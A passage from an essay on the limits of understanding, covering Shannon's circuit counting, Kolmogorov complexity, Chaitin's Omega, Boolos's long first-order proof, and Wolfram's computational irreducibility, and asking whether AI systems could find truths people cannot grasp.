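3. Did Anna vote yes, and is the answer to question 1 yes?
4. Did Anna vote no, and is the answer to question 2 yes?
5. Is the answer to question 3 or question 4 yes?

This method works for every *yes-or-no function*, which is any rule that gives a yes or a no for each combination of yes-or-no variables. The clerk picks one variable, works out what the rule gives if that variable is yes and what it gives if it is no, and uses three more steps to choose between the two results. Each result depends on one variable fewer than before, so she can split it again, until only two variables are left and a single step is enough. The University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits* calls circuits built from simple steps "universal" because they can compute every such function. If G(n) is the number of steps this method takes for n variables,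 then

G(2) = 1 and G(n) = 2G(n − 1) + 3,

which gives G(n) = 2ⁿ − 3. Three variables take 5 steps, ten take 1,021, and a hundred take about 10³⁰.

There are often much shorter ways to compute a function. For example, to find out whether an odd number of 100 people voted yes, a clerk can combine the first two votes, then combine the result with the third vote, and so on, which takes only 99 steps. But Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, proved in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) that most functions cannot be computed in a short way. His proof was about networks of electrical switches, and lecture notes from Duke University apply the same idea to circuits made of simple steps.

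Shannon's proof only requires counting. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no variables, and a function can give either answer for each combination, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. Five variables already allow about 4.3 billion. A recipe with s steps has far fewer possibilities. Each step applies one of 16 two-input rules to a pair of things, chosen from the n variables and the results of the s steps, so the number of recipes is at most

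(16(n + s)²)ˢ.

Each recipe computes one function. For large n, there are far fewer recipes than functions unless s is more than about 2ⁿ/(2n), so nearly all functions need at least that many steps.

| Variables | Steps that nearly every function needs | Time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 26,000 | about 7 hours |
| 40 | more than 13 billion | over 400 years |
| 100 | more than 6 × 10²⁷ | about 2 × 10²⁰ years |

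Shannon's result doesn't show that AI systems reason in ways too long for people. Most of these functions are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to compute, and the count limits machines as much as people. Mistral's model chooses a token with about 104 billion operations, so the function it computes is one of the rare ones that need relatively few. The result is a problem for the universality argument because a person could "in theory" compute all the other functions too, including those that no computer could finish before the stars burn out. Her ability to compute something in small steps is therefore very weak evidence that she could understand it.

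### When more time makes a difference in kind

Aaronson argues that some differences in quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences in quality, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. This counts against a universalist who might say that the number of steps is only a practical matter. Computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the number of steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the number.

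Aaronson thinks our ordinary idea of knowledge already depends on this difference. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Someone might try to break the record by announcing "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That number exists, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would say this person knows it. Aaronson's explanation is that we know a fast way to write out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 but no similarly fast way to find the next prime. He suggests that knowing something often means being able to answer a family of questions in a reasonable amount of time.

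A time limit makes sense for understanding too. A person simulating an AI model by hand could work out its answer to a question about what would happen if one part of a proof were different, but at 3,300 years a token, the answer would take too long to be useful. Even if she could do the arithmetic instantly, she would only be passing on the model's answers.

Aaronson also applies the idea to Searle's room. A machine could hold a conversation by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. The table would be finite, but too large to fit in the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics argue that a program small enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason, which the table would lack. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but doesn't commit to it. If the critics are right, anyone trying to understand what the program understands should look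 for its concepts and ignore most of its arithmetic.

The universalist's best reply to Shannon and Aaronson is that people don't have to repeat another mind's steps if they can find a concept that makes most of them unnecessary. For example, someone could check whether 11 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 10 holes by trying all 10¹¹ ways to assign them, which would take about 3,200 years at one per second. But anyone who can count can see immediately that there are more pigeons than holes. Aaronson reports that the computer programs of his time, given this kind of puzzle as a logical formula, took an exponential number of steps trying possibilities. Researchers have proved that large classes of methods can do no better.

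Better concepts have often helped people understand things, but universality requires that a better concept always exist. No concept can escape Shannon's count, because any shorter recipe it gave for calculating a function would already be included in the count. Even when a good concept exists, people may never find it. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that there might be an efficient program for imitating a person in conversation that nobody could find without an impossibly long search. A good explanation could be just as hard to find.

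### Whose understanding the argument covers

The universality argument doesn't apply to an unaided person, because Turing's clerk needs paper. It also fails for a person who has paper but only a working lifetime, because she couldn't finish calculating a single token of an AI system's output by hand. She may still understand the system's proof if somebody finds a good explanation, but the argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one. A community working over generations could finish some of the calculations and would have longer to look for better concepts, but it might not find them.

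The argument shows that an idealised person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation, but not that she would understand the result. She could read every possible 400-page book, so she would eventually reach any book that explained a truth in a way she could follow. Deutsch believes that everything that can be explained has an explanation people can follow, and McGinn does not, but Turing's result doesn't prove either view.

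## Truths that have no short explanation

A list of a thousand numbers that begins 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and continues the same way has a short, complete explanation, "They are the squares." If a lottery machine produced the numbers instead, the only complete explanation may be the list itself. A better concept wouldn't shorten it, and a superhuman reasoner would have no advantage over a person, because there is no pattern to find.

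### Most strings have no pattern

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can start with a translator for another, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string.

Counting shows that hardly any strings have a much shorter program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that saves more than k bits must have fewer than n − k bits, and the number of such programs is at most

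1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For a record of a million coin tosses, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter exists is less than one in a million.

The first million digits of π look just as patternless, and each digit appears about a tenth of the time. But a program of a few hundred characters can calculate all of them. A person who saw the digits without knowing where they came from might search for a rule for years and wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

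### What nobody can prove about a string

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any given set of axioms can prove strings to be complex only up to a certain size. His argument works by contradiction:

1. Take some axioms that prove only true statements, and write a program that goes through all possible proofs from them, shortest first. Suppose this program has 10,000 bits.
2. Tell the program to stop when it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above one million bits, and to print that string. Writing the number "one million" adds only a few dozen bits.
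3. If there is such a proof, the program will find one and print the string.
4. A program of little more than 10,000 bits has then printed a string that supposedly no program under a million bits can print, which is impossible.
5. The axioms therefore don't prove this about any string.

The figure of 10,000 is invented, but the argument works for any figure. The counting argument shows that nearly all strings of two million bits have a complexity above one million, but these axioms can't prove that any particular string does.

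### Omega

Chaitin also defined a number, Ω (omega), whose digits are as hard to explain as coin tosses. Imagine a computer that gets its program from tosses of a fair coin. Ω is the probability that the program eventually halts:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the sum could exceed 1.

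Suppose a toy language has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 halt. Then Ω is ½ + ⅛, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows Ω can find out which programs halt by running all four at once and adding up the shares of those that have halted. Once 0 and 110 have halted, the total is 0.101, and she knows that the other two will run forever, since either would push the total above Ω if it halted.

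In a real language, the first N bits of Ω similarly determine whether each program of up to N bits halts. A short program could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a few thousand bits of Ω would settle the conjecture, though the computation could take unimaginably long. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls Ω the "number of Wisdom" and quotes a remark that it "can be known of, but not known, through human reason".

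Turing proved that no program can tell in general which programs halt, so no program can output all the bits of Ω. In the language that Chaitin uses in *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program that outputs the first N bits must be more than N − 8,000 bits long. *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* explains that a theory can likewise prove the values of only about as many bits of Ω as its own complexity, plus a constant. To prove more, mathematicians would have to add roughly one bit of axioms for each additional bit of Ω.

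In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin calls the bits of Omega mathematical facts that are "true for no reason (no reason simpler than they are)". He presents them as a counterexample to Leibniz's principle that everything true is true for a reason.

Each bit of Ω is 0 or 1 because certain programs halt and others don't, and Chaitin accepts in *Leibniz, Randomness and the Halting Probability* that every bit is "mathematically determined". But nobody can state the reason for the bits more briefly than by listing the bits themselves.

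It is also unclear how much we can learn about ordinary mathematics from Ω. Its value depends on the programming language, and Chaitin designed it to pack as much unprovable information as possible into each bit. He encoded the bits in an equation about whole numbers, which shows that arithmetic contains such facts, but he constructed the equation for that purpose. His results don't show that questions mathematicians would ask anyway have answers of this kind.

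Chaitin's theorem limits what axioms can prove about complexity and about Ω, but not how complex their other consequences can be. Chaitin has compared it to saying that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem, which is wrong if taken literally. For example, the axiom "everything equals itself" fits on one line, but it proves n = n for a number n with a million random digits, and that theorem is far more complex than the axiom.

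### A proof too long for the universe

The length of a theorem's proof depends on what the axioms let people talk about. First-order logic allows statements about all numbers. Second-order logic also allows statements about all sets of numbers, third-order logic about all sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that moving to the next order shortens some proofs "by an extraordinary amount" (quoted in Ketland, 2005, *Some more curious inferences*). For any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length l in the higher system but no proof of length g(l) or less in the lower one.

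The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It uses a function f with three rules:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

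The "stack" is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on, with 65,536 twos in all. The number f(5, 5) is far larger.

Now suppose that 1 is red, and that whenever a number is red, the next number is red too. Then f(5, 5) is clearly red. But Boolos allows only these two premises and the three rules, so a first-order proof can't appeal to a general principle of induction. It has to show, in effect, that 1 is red, so 2 is red, so 3 is red, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard first-order system, any derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports that Boolos concluded no creature or device could ever write one down. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that adding lemmas wouldn't help, because the lemma required is about properties in general, and first-order logic can't express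 it.

In second-order logic, the proof takes less than a page:

1. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, also contains the next number.
2. Let N be the set of everything that belongs to all inductive sets. N is itself inductive, so it contains 5.
3. The red numbers form an inductive set, so everything in N is red.
4. Call n *good* if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N, and each later value is two more than the one before.
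5. If n is good, so is n + 1. The value f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is in N. Each later value is f(n, y), where y is the value before it. If y is in N, so is f(n, y), because n is good.
6. The good numbers therefore form an inductive set, so 5 is good. This means that f(5, 5) is in N, and by step 3 it is red.

A reader can understand the proof without knowing how large f(5, 5) is. Anyone who understands it can also see that it works for f(100, 100), and that it would fail if a red number were followed by one that wasn't red.

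Boolos thought people recognise the conclusion so easily that first-order logic can't be a good model of how they reason. The pigeonhole principle is a more ordinary example. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them must share a house, but Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this would probably need more than 100 million symbols if it didn't mention numbers or sets.

### Whether a long proof will shrink

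The short proof depends on two definitions, "inductive" and "good", that aren't in the premises. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs automatically. The programs couldn't solve it on their own. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one for saying that f(x, y) is in N, a program called E found a proof in about 14 seconds and discovered the necessary lemmas itself. These programs had no good way to introduce new definitions. AI systems based on language models work differently, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do.

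A proof can therefore be impossibly long just because nobody has found the right concept. There is no general method for finding out whether a given proof is like this. Within one system, a computer could in theory check whether any shorter text proves the theorem, but for a proof of 1,000 characters, there are already more such texts than atoms in the observable universe. If nobody has a proof yet, even this method isn't available, because no program can calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of an arbitrary statement. Such a program could decide which statements have proofs by checking every text up to that length, and Turing and Alonzo Church showed that this is impossible.

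Allowing new axioms makes the question harder to pose, because anyone can give a theorem a one-line proof by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. A shorter proof in a stronger system helps only if people have an independent reason to accept the new axioms, as most mathematicians do for axioms about sets of numbers. Rewriting the Riemann files showed that the first version was longer than necessary, but not how short a later version could be.

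### Is understanding compression?

Chaitin argues that short proofs matter because understanding is compression, a thesis he supports in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*. If he is right, neither a person nor an AI system can understand an incompressible truth.

The philosopher Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one line. An experienced logician remembers only the main idea and some general methods, and can work out the rest.

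One objection is that some compression doesn't aid understanding. All of basic logic can be written with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". This makes the system more economical but much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld replies that only compression that people can use counts, so the theory ties understanding to what human minds can do.

Another problem is that a person can have a very short rule without knowing why it works. She might memorise the formula

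π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

and use it to calculate digits of π, but have no idea what these fractions have to do with circles. Wilkenfeld could answer that someone who can derive the formula understands π better because she can generate more from what she knows. That seems right, but it suggests that the connections between ideas matter as well as their length. *Compressing Graphs* accordingly combines the theory with Grimm's account of understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another.

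### Longer rules are harder to learn

Experiments suggest that people find compressible material easier to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman taught people to recognise imaginary species of amoeba that differed in features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. He measured the complexity of each species by the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. "Large and dark, or large and light" reduces to "large", which has one term, but "large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened and has four.

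Participants saw all the amoebas, divided into members and non-members of the species, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified them one at a time from memory. Across 41 types of concept, they made more mistakes when the formula was longer. Formula length and whether the members or the non-members were the smaller group together explained about half of the variation in performance.

Feldman used approximate methods to shorten his formulas, and at least one isn't as short as possible. He gives a length of six to a type of rule that can be written with four terms, such as "round and not large, or not round and not dark". Earlier experiments had found this type harder to learn than "large and dark, or small and light", which also has four terms, so length can't explain why it was harder.

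The length of a formula also depends on the available vocabulary. Some of Feldman's longer formulas would be shorter in a language with a word for "exactly one of the two", as we would expect from chunking.

Chater (2000) asked in a commentary on the experiment, *The logic of human learning*, how far the result applies to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned irregular categories. Chess masters' poor memory for random positions fits the same pattern. But these tasks all use small amounts of material, and they test whether people can remember or classify it, not whether they can explain it.

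### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

A short description can also be useless if working out what follows from it takes too long. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called *logical depth*, roughly the time a string's shortest program takes to produce it. A record of coin tosses is complex but shallow, since its shortest program contains the record and only has to print it. The 200-terabyte record of the Pythagorean triples proof has a short description, the search program that produced it, but it is deep because the search takes so much computation.

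An endgame tablebase is similar. A short program containing the rules of chess could rebuild the whole table, so the table is highly compressible. If the longest endings have no short explanation, it is because no short rule gives the right move quickly.

Depth is a serious problem for the idea that understanding is compression. The rules of chess compress every fact about chess endings, and the axioms of a mathematical system compress all its theorems, but a person can know the rules or the axioms without understanding everything that follows from them. Wilkenfeld can avoid this problem by requiring that a person be able to work out the facts from the description herself. Understanding then requires a description short enough to remember and quick enough to use.

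Every theorem that people can state briefly has at least one proof with a short description, or low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can find a proof by going through all possible proofs in order. That proof may still be millions of pages long, and the search for it may take longer than the age of the universe. A mathematician who says that such a theorem has no short explanation must therefore mean that it has no short proof, or that nobody can work out the proof from its short description in a reasonable time.

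### Powerful predictors are complex

The computer scientist Shane Legg showed that a limit on compression also applies to prediction programs. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he considers programs that read the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For every predictor, there is a sequence of bits that it always gets wrong. Someone can produce this sequence by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each bit it predicts. The program for doing this is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, which means no short program can learn them all, even with unlimited time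 and data.

Legg also proved that for large enough n, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability, although such predictors exist. He estimated that an n of only around 1,000 bits is enough. His proof is much like Chaitin's. If the system contained such a proof, a short program could search for it and print a predictor more complex than the program itself, which is impossible.

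These results are about predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, which is a very demanding standard. A simple predictor can learn many complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. Legg also showed that a single small predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore too slow to compute in practice, and AI companies don't train their models on that kind of data.

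His theorem therefore doesn't explain why today's language models are so large. The small predictor tries enormous numbers of programs, which would take far too long, and large models may need their size partly to answer quickly. Whatever the reason for their size, people may understand each answer a model gives and still have no short account of how the whole model works.

### What AI systems are likely to find

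AI systems can't establish many facts like the bits of Ω, because Chaitin's limit applies to them too. They may still find truths whose shortest usable explanation is very long.

How likely a truth is to have no short explanation depends on the field. Mathematicians usually ask questions they can state briefly, so the difficulty is depth or proof length. Biology is more likely to involve long lists of unrelated facts. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, many of them the result of accidents in evolution, and ordinary compression programs shorten it only a little. An AI model that predicted how cells respond to drugs might need a huge number of such facts. But if it made good predictions about drugs it had never seen, it would have to be using some regularities, which people could try to learn.

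A larger mind can also hold a longer explanation. If each of the 1.05 trillion parameters in Mistral's model takes up 16 bits, they total about 2.1 terabytes, roughly 3,200 times what a person could read in 60 years at 10 bits a second. This is only a rough comparison, because many of the parameters are probably redundant and people also learn without reading. Even so, a truth's shortest explanation could fit inside an AI system and still be too long for any one person to read.

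## Processes that cannot be predicted without running them

A process is *computationally irreducible* if there is no appreciably faster way to find its outcome than running it step by step, however simple its rule. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s and made it central to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

### Rule 90 and rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black and white cells and a rule that gives every cell its next colour, depending only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The number of a rule comes from reading its eight results as a binary number, with black as 1:

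| Present colours | ■■■ | ■■□ | ■□■ | ■□□ | □■■ | □■□ | □□■ | □□□ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | □ | ■ | □ | ■ | ■ | □ | ■ | □ |
| Rule 30 | □ | □ | □ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ |

Starting from one black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | ■ | ■ |
| 1 | ■□■ | ■■■ |
| 2 | ■□□□■ | ■■□□■ |
| 3 | ■□■□■□■ | ■■□■■■■ |
| 4 | ■□□□□□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |
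| 5 | ■□■□□□□□■□■ | ■■□■■■■□■■■ |
| 6 | ■□□□■□□□■□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□□■□□■ |
| 7 | ■□■□■□■□■□■□■□■ | ■■□■■■■□□■■■■■■ |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. The pattern therefore matches Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Odd numbers correspond to black cells and even numbers to white ones, with an extra white cell between neighbouring numbers. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only the two end cells are black.

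A quick test identifies the odd numbers. Counting from 0, number i in row n is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where i has a 1. The binary form of 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000, which contains seven 1s. Each of these places can hold a 1 or a 0 in i, so row 1,000,000 has 2⁷ = 128 black cells, and the other 1,999,873 are white. Running the rule to reach this row would take about a trillion cell updates. Someone who understands the shortcut can also predict what happens if the first row has two black cells. Each produces its own triangle, and any cell that would be black in both triangles is white.

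Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30, although parts of its pattern are easy to predict. Every row from step 2 onwards begins with two black cells and a white one, and the fourth cell alternates between white and black from row to row, so row 1,000,000 begins ■■□□. But the column under the first black cell, which begins ■■□■■■□□, shows no such regularity. In October 2019, Wolfram announced prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever settles into a repeating pattern, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n.

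### Random, chaotic and incompressible processes

Rule 30 looks random but involves no chance. Anyone who starts it again from one black cell will get the same rows.

It also differs from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting state grow until they ruin the prediction. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.14159… becomes 0.4159…. This process is chaotic because any error grows tenfold at each step, but it has an obvious shortcut, since the state after a million steps is given by the starting number's digits from decimal place 1,000,001 onward. Someone who knows only 20 decimals can't predict anything after 20 steps because she lacks data, whereas with rule 30 she has all the data and still has to compute every step.

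Weather is a practical example of chaos. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that forecasts from simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurements extend this range only slowly. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days.

The rows of rule 30 are compressible. Row one billion has about two billion cells, but the rule, the first row and the number of steps describe it completely.

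### What is proved

The strongest results concern the cellular automaton rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, 2009). Cook published a proof in 2004 that the rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable first row.

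*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof into two parts. The first shows that some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal computer. A cyclic tag system is a very simple machine that repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, depending on that symbol, may add the next block from a fixed list to the end. The second part shows that rule 110 can imitate that cyclic tag system using gliders, which are patterns that travel along the row at a constant speed until they collide.

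Universality makes some questions about rule 110 undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly for every starting row. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives one of Cook's examples, the question of whether a particular type of glider will ever appear.

That limit applies to predicting the infinite future, and there might still be a fast way to reach step one million. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) reports that if many processors working in parallel could always predict t steps of rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power of the logarithm of t, they could achieve similar speed on every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but no one has proved it. Even if they are right, the result rules out only enormous speedups. A parallel method that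 took a thousand steps to predict a million would not contradict it.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as proof, because Wolfram's original definition was loose. It required that step n can be reached only by going through every earlier step. Zwirn and Delahaye point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) that this is too strict. A program could compute the rows of rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap the colours back at the end. It would not be a shortcut, even though it would never produce the real earlier rows.

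Their own definition allows such detours. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its state for any given n also produces, in order, data from which a second program could quickly recover each earlier state. "Quickly" means in much less time than an average step takes. They then prove that no program can beat the best step-by-step run by more than a constant factor:

1. Take any program that computes the state of an irreducible process for every n.
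2. Add the second program, so that the combination writes out each earlier state as it goes.
3. The combination is now a step-by-step run, and it takes hardly any longer than the original program.
4. The original program therefore can't be much faster than the best step-by-step run.

The definition has to cover every n, since any single answer has a trivial shortcut, a program that simply prints it.

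Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any particular process meets their definition. They list rule 30, rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal as candidates. The powers of 2 don't belong on the list, because a person can get from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ with 19 squarings and 6 doublings instead of 999,999 doublings, which saves nearly all the work if they use a fast method of multiplication. Even specialists can overlook a shortcut, so the fact that nobody has found one for rule 30 is only moderate evidence that none exists.

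Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut. For instance, there are problems that a program can solve in slightly more than n² steps for an input of length n, but that no program can solve within n² steps. But the proofs rely on problems constructed for the purpose. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducible processes are common in nature and that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible, remains a conjecture.

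### Predicting the outline

People rarely need to predict every detail of a process. Nobody could predict the path of a single air molecule in an office beyond a few collisions (*Prediction*, 2010), but engineers can still predict the air's temperature and pressure.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar large-scale descriptions of all 256 elementary automata. They used coarse-graining, which divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single larger cell. A coarse description is valid if running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining the row always gives the same result as coarse-graining the row first and then running a new rule for one step.

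Rule 146 is a good example. Its small-scale pattern looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple description using blocks of three cells, in which a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. This works because under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Stretches of three or more black cells therefore never form or grow, and existing ones lose one cell at each end in every step. A stretch of 31 cells will be down to 3 after 14 steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row.

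Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they failed on these only because they lacked the computing power.

The figure of 240 makes the reply to Wolfram look stronger than it is, because some of the descriptions contain very little information. Rule 110 never produces the pattern □■□■□, so if we mark each block of five cells black when it has this pattern and white otherwise, we can correctly predict that every block after the first row will be white. *Prediction* claims that the right coarse description makes rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable", but this one leaves out everything interesting about the rule. The more informative descriptions of rule 110 are hardly simpler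 than the original. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 possible patterns, which left 63.

Some processes may also have no useful outline. Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict a chaotic system's statistics without predicting its exact path, but that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

### What happens next and why it happens

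Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, people could never understand consciousness, because understanding something means being able to predict the result, or at least to anticipate it intuitively. This standard is too strict. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which black cells are cars and each car moves one place to the right if the space in front of it is empty. When several cars are stuck in a queue, the front car drives off at each step while new cars join the back, so the jam moves backwards although no car does. Someone who sees this understands why jams move backwards, can say what would change if fewer cars arrived, and can apply the idea to people queuing at a door, all without predicting where each car will be in an hour.

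Rule 184 is easy to predict, but people can have the same kind of understanding of a process whose details cannot be predicted without running it, as may be true of rule 146. They can know why rule 146's solid black stretches shrink without knowing what the other cells will do.

Some questions have no answer at that level. Suppose a particular cell in the middle of row one billion of rule 30 is black. It is black because the three cells above it had certain colours, which depended on the cells above them, and so on back to the first row. If rule 30 is irreducible, there is no general way to shorten this explanation. It is complete, but too long for anyone to see from it what the result depends on.

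### A limit for machines as well

If a process has no shortcut, an AI system can't find one either. It can run the steps on faster hardware and report a result that nobody else has, but it won't understand why the result came out that way any better than a person who reads it. Nobody can explain such a result, so irreducibility doesn't give machines explanations that people can't grasp.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram likewise argues that even a much larger brain could not overcome irreducibility. He says that every irreducible process also contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that make it possible to predict some of the process's behavior without running every step, and that a larger brain could use more of them. He thinks that concepts capture such regularities. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, but he says a neural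 network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of them unnamed. He leaves open whether these would be useful outside that network.

If Wolfram is right, AI systems can surpass human understanding only where there are shortcuts for predicting a process without running it. People could try to learn those shortcuts, as chess grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's concepts, but some may be too long for one person to learn, or there may be too many of them.

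Wolfram's claim about pockets of reducibility is only partly reassuring, because a process could have infinitely many such regularities without one that answers the question a person is asking. The first four cells of each row of rule 30 are one such pocket, and the pattern that rule 110 never produces is another, but neither helps much in predicting the rest of either process.

Another criticism is that a complicated-looking pattern is poor evidence that a process is irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how someone represents a problem. The shortcut for Rule 90, for example, is hard to see in the coloured cells but easy to see in binary numbers.

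Wolfram also says that language models, like people, need outside help with long calculations. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript*, he calls his company's software a "computational neural implant" for AI systems. He has a commercial interest in this view, but it is reasonable, because a model that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word can't run a long program while producing a single word. It has to write out the steps or call another program.

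The formal definition of irreducibility covers processes that can continue for any number of steps, so it does not apply to a single answer from an AI model, which is a finite calculation. Engineers who know every parameter of a model still have to run it to see what it will write, but a simpler account may predict its behaviour well enough. Researchers have to look for such an account to find out whether one exists.

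Irreducibility is similarly weak evidence that nobody could understand a particular result from an AI system. Wolfram argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that there will always be more irreducible computations to do, but admits that people may not care about them. Mathematicians mostly choose questions because they expect the answers to connect with other ideas, and such connections are regularities that people may be able to learn.

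An AI system could also show that a process thought to be irreducible is not. Suppose it reliably gave the colour of any cell in the middle column of rule 30, even billions of steps ahead, in far less time than the fastest known program. Its success would be strong evidence of a shortcut, which mathematicians could then try to find.

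## Checking an answer without understanding it

If an AI system gave the colour of a cell deep inside rule 30, a person might have to run the rule to check it. Many other answers are much easier to check than to find. To factor 8,051, a person can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone told that the factors are 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

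The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If two factors have 300 digits each, a person can check them by multiplying them together, which takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications and some addition. At one multiplication a second, that is about 25 hours of multiplying. No published method would let ordinary computers find those factors in a reasonable time, although nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

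Computer scientists call a large class of such questions NP. NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is the certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP cannot be solved quickly, but no one has proved it.

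The definition guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". In the Pythagorean triples problem, the red-and-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is a certificate, but nobody has found a short one showing that no colouring works up to 7,825.

### Questioning a prover

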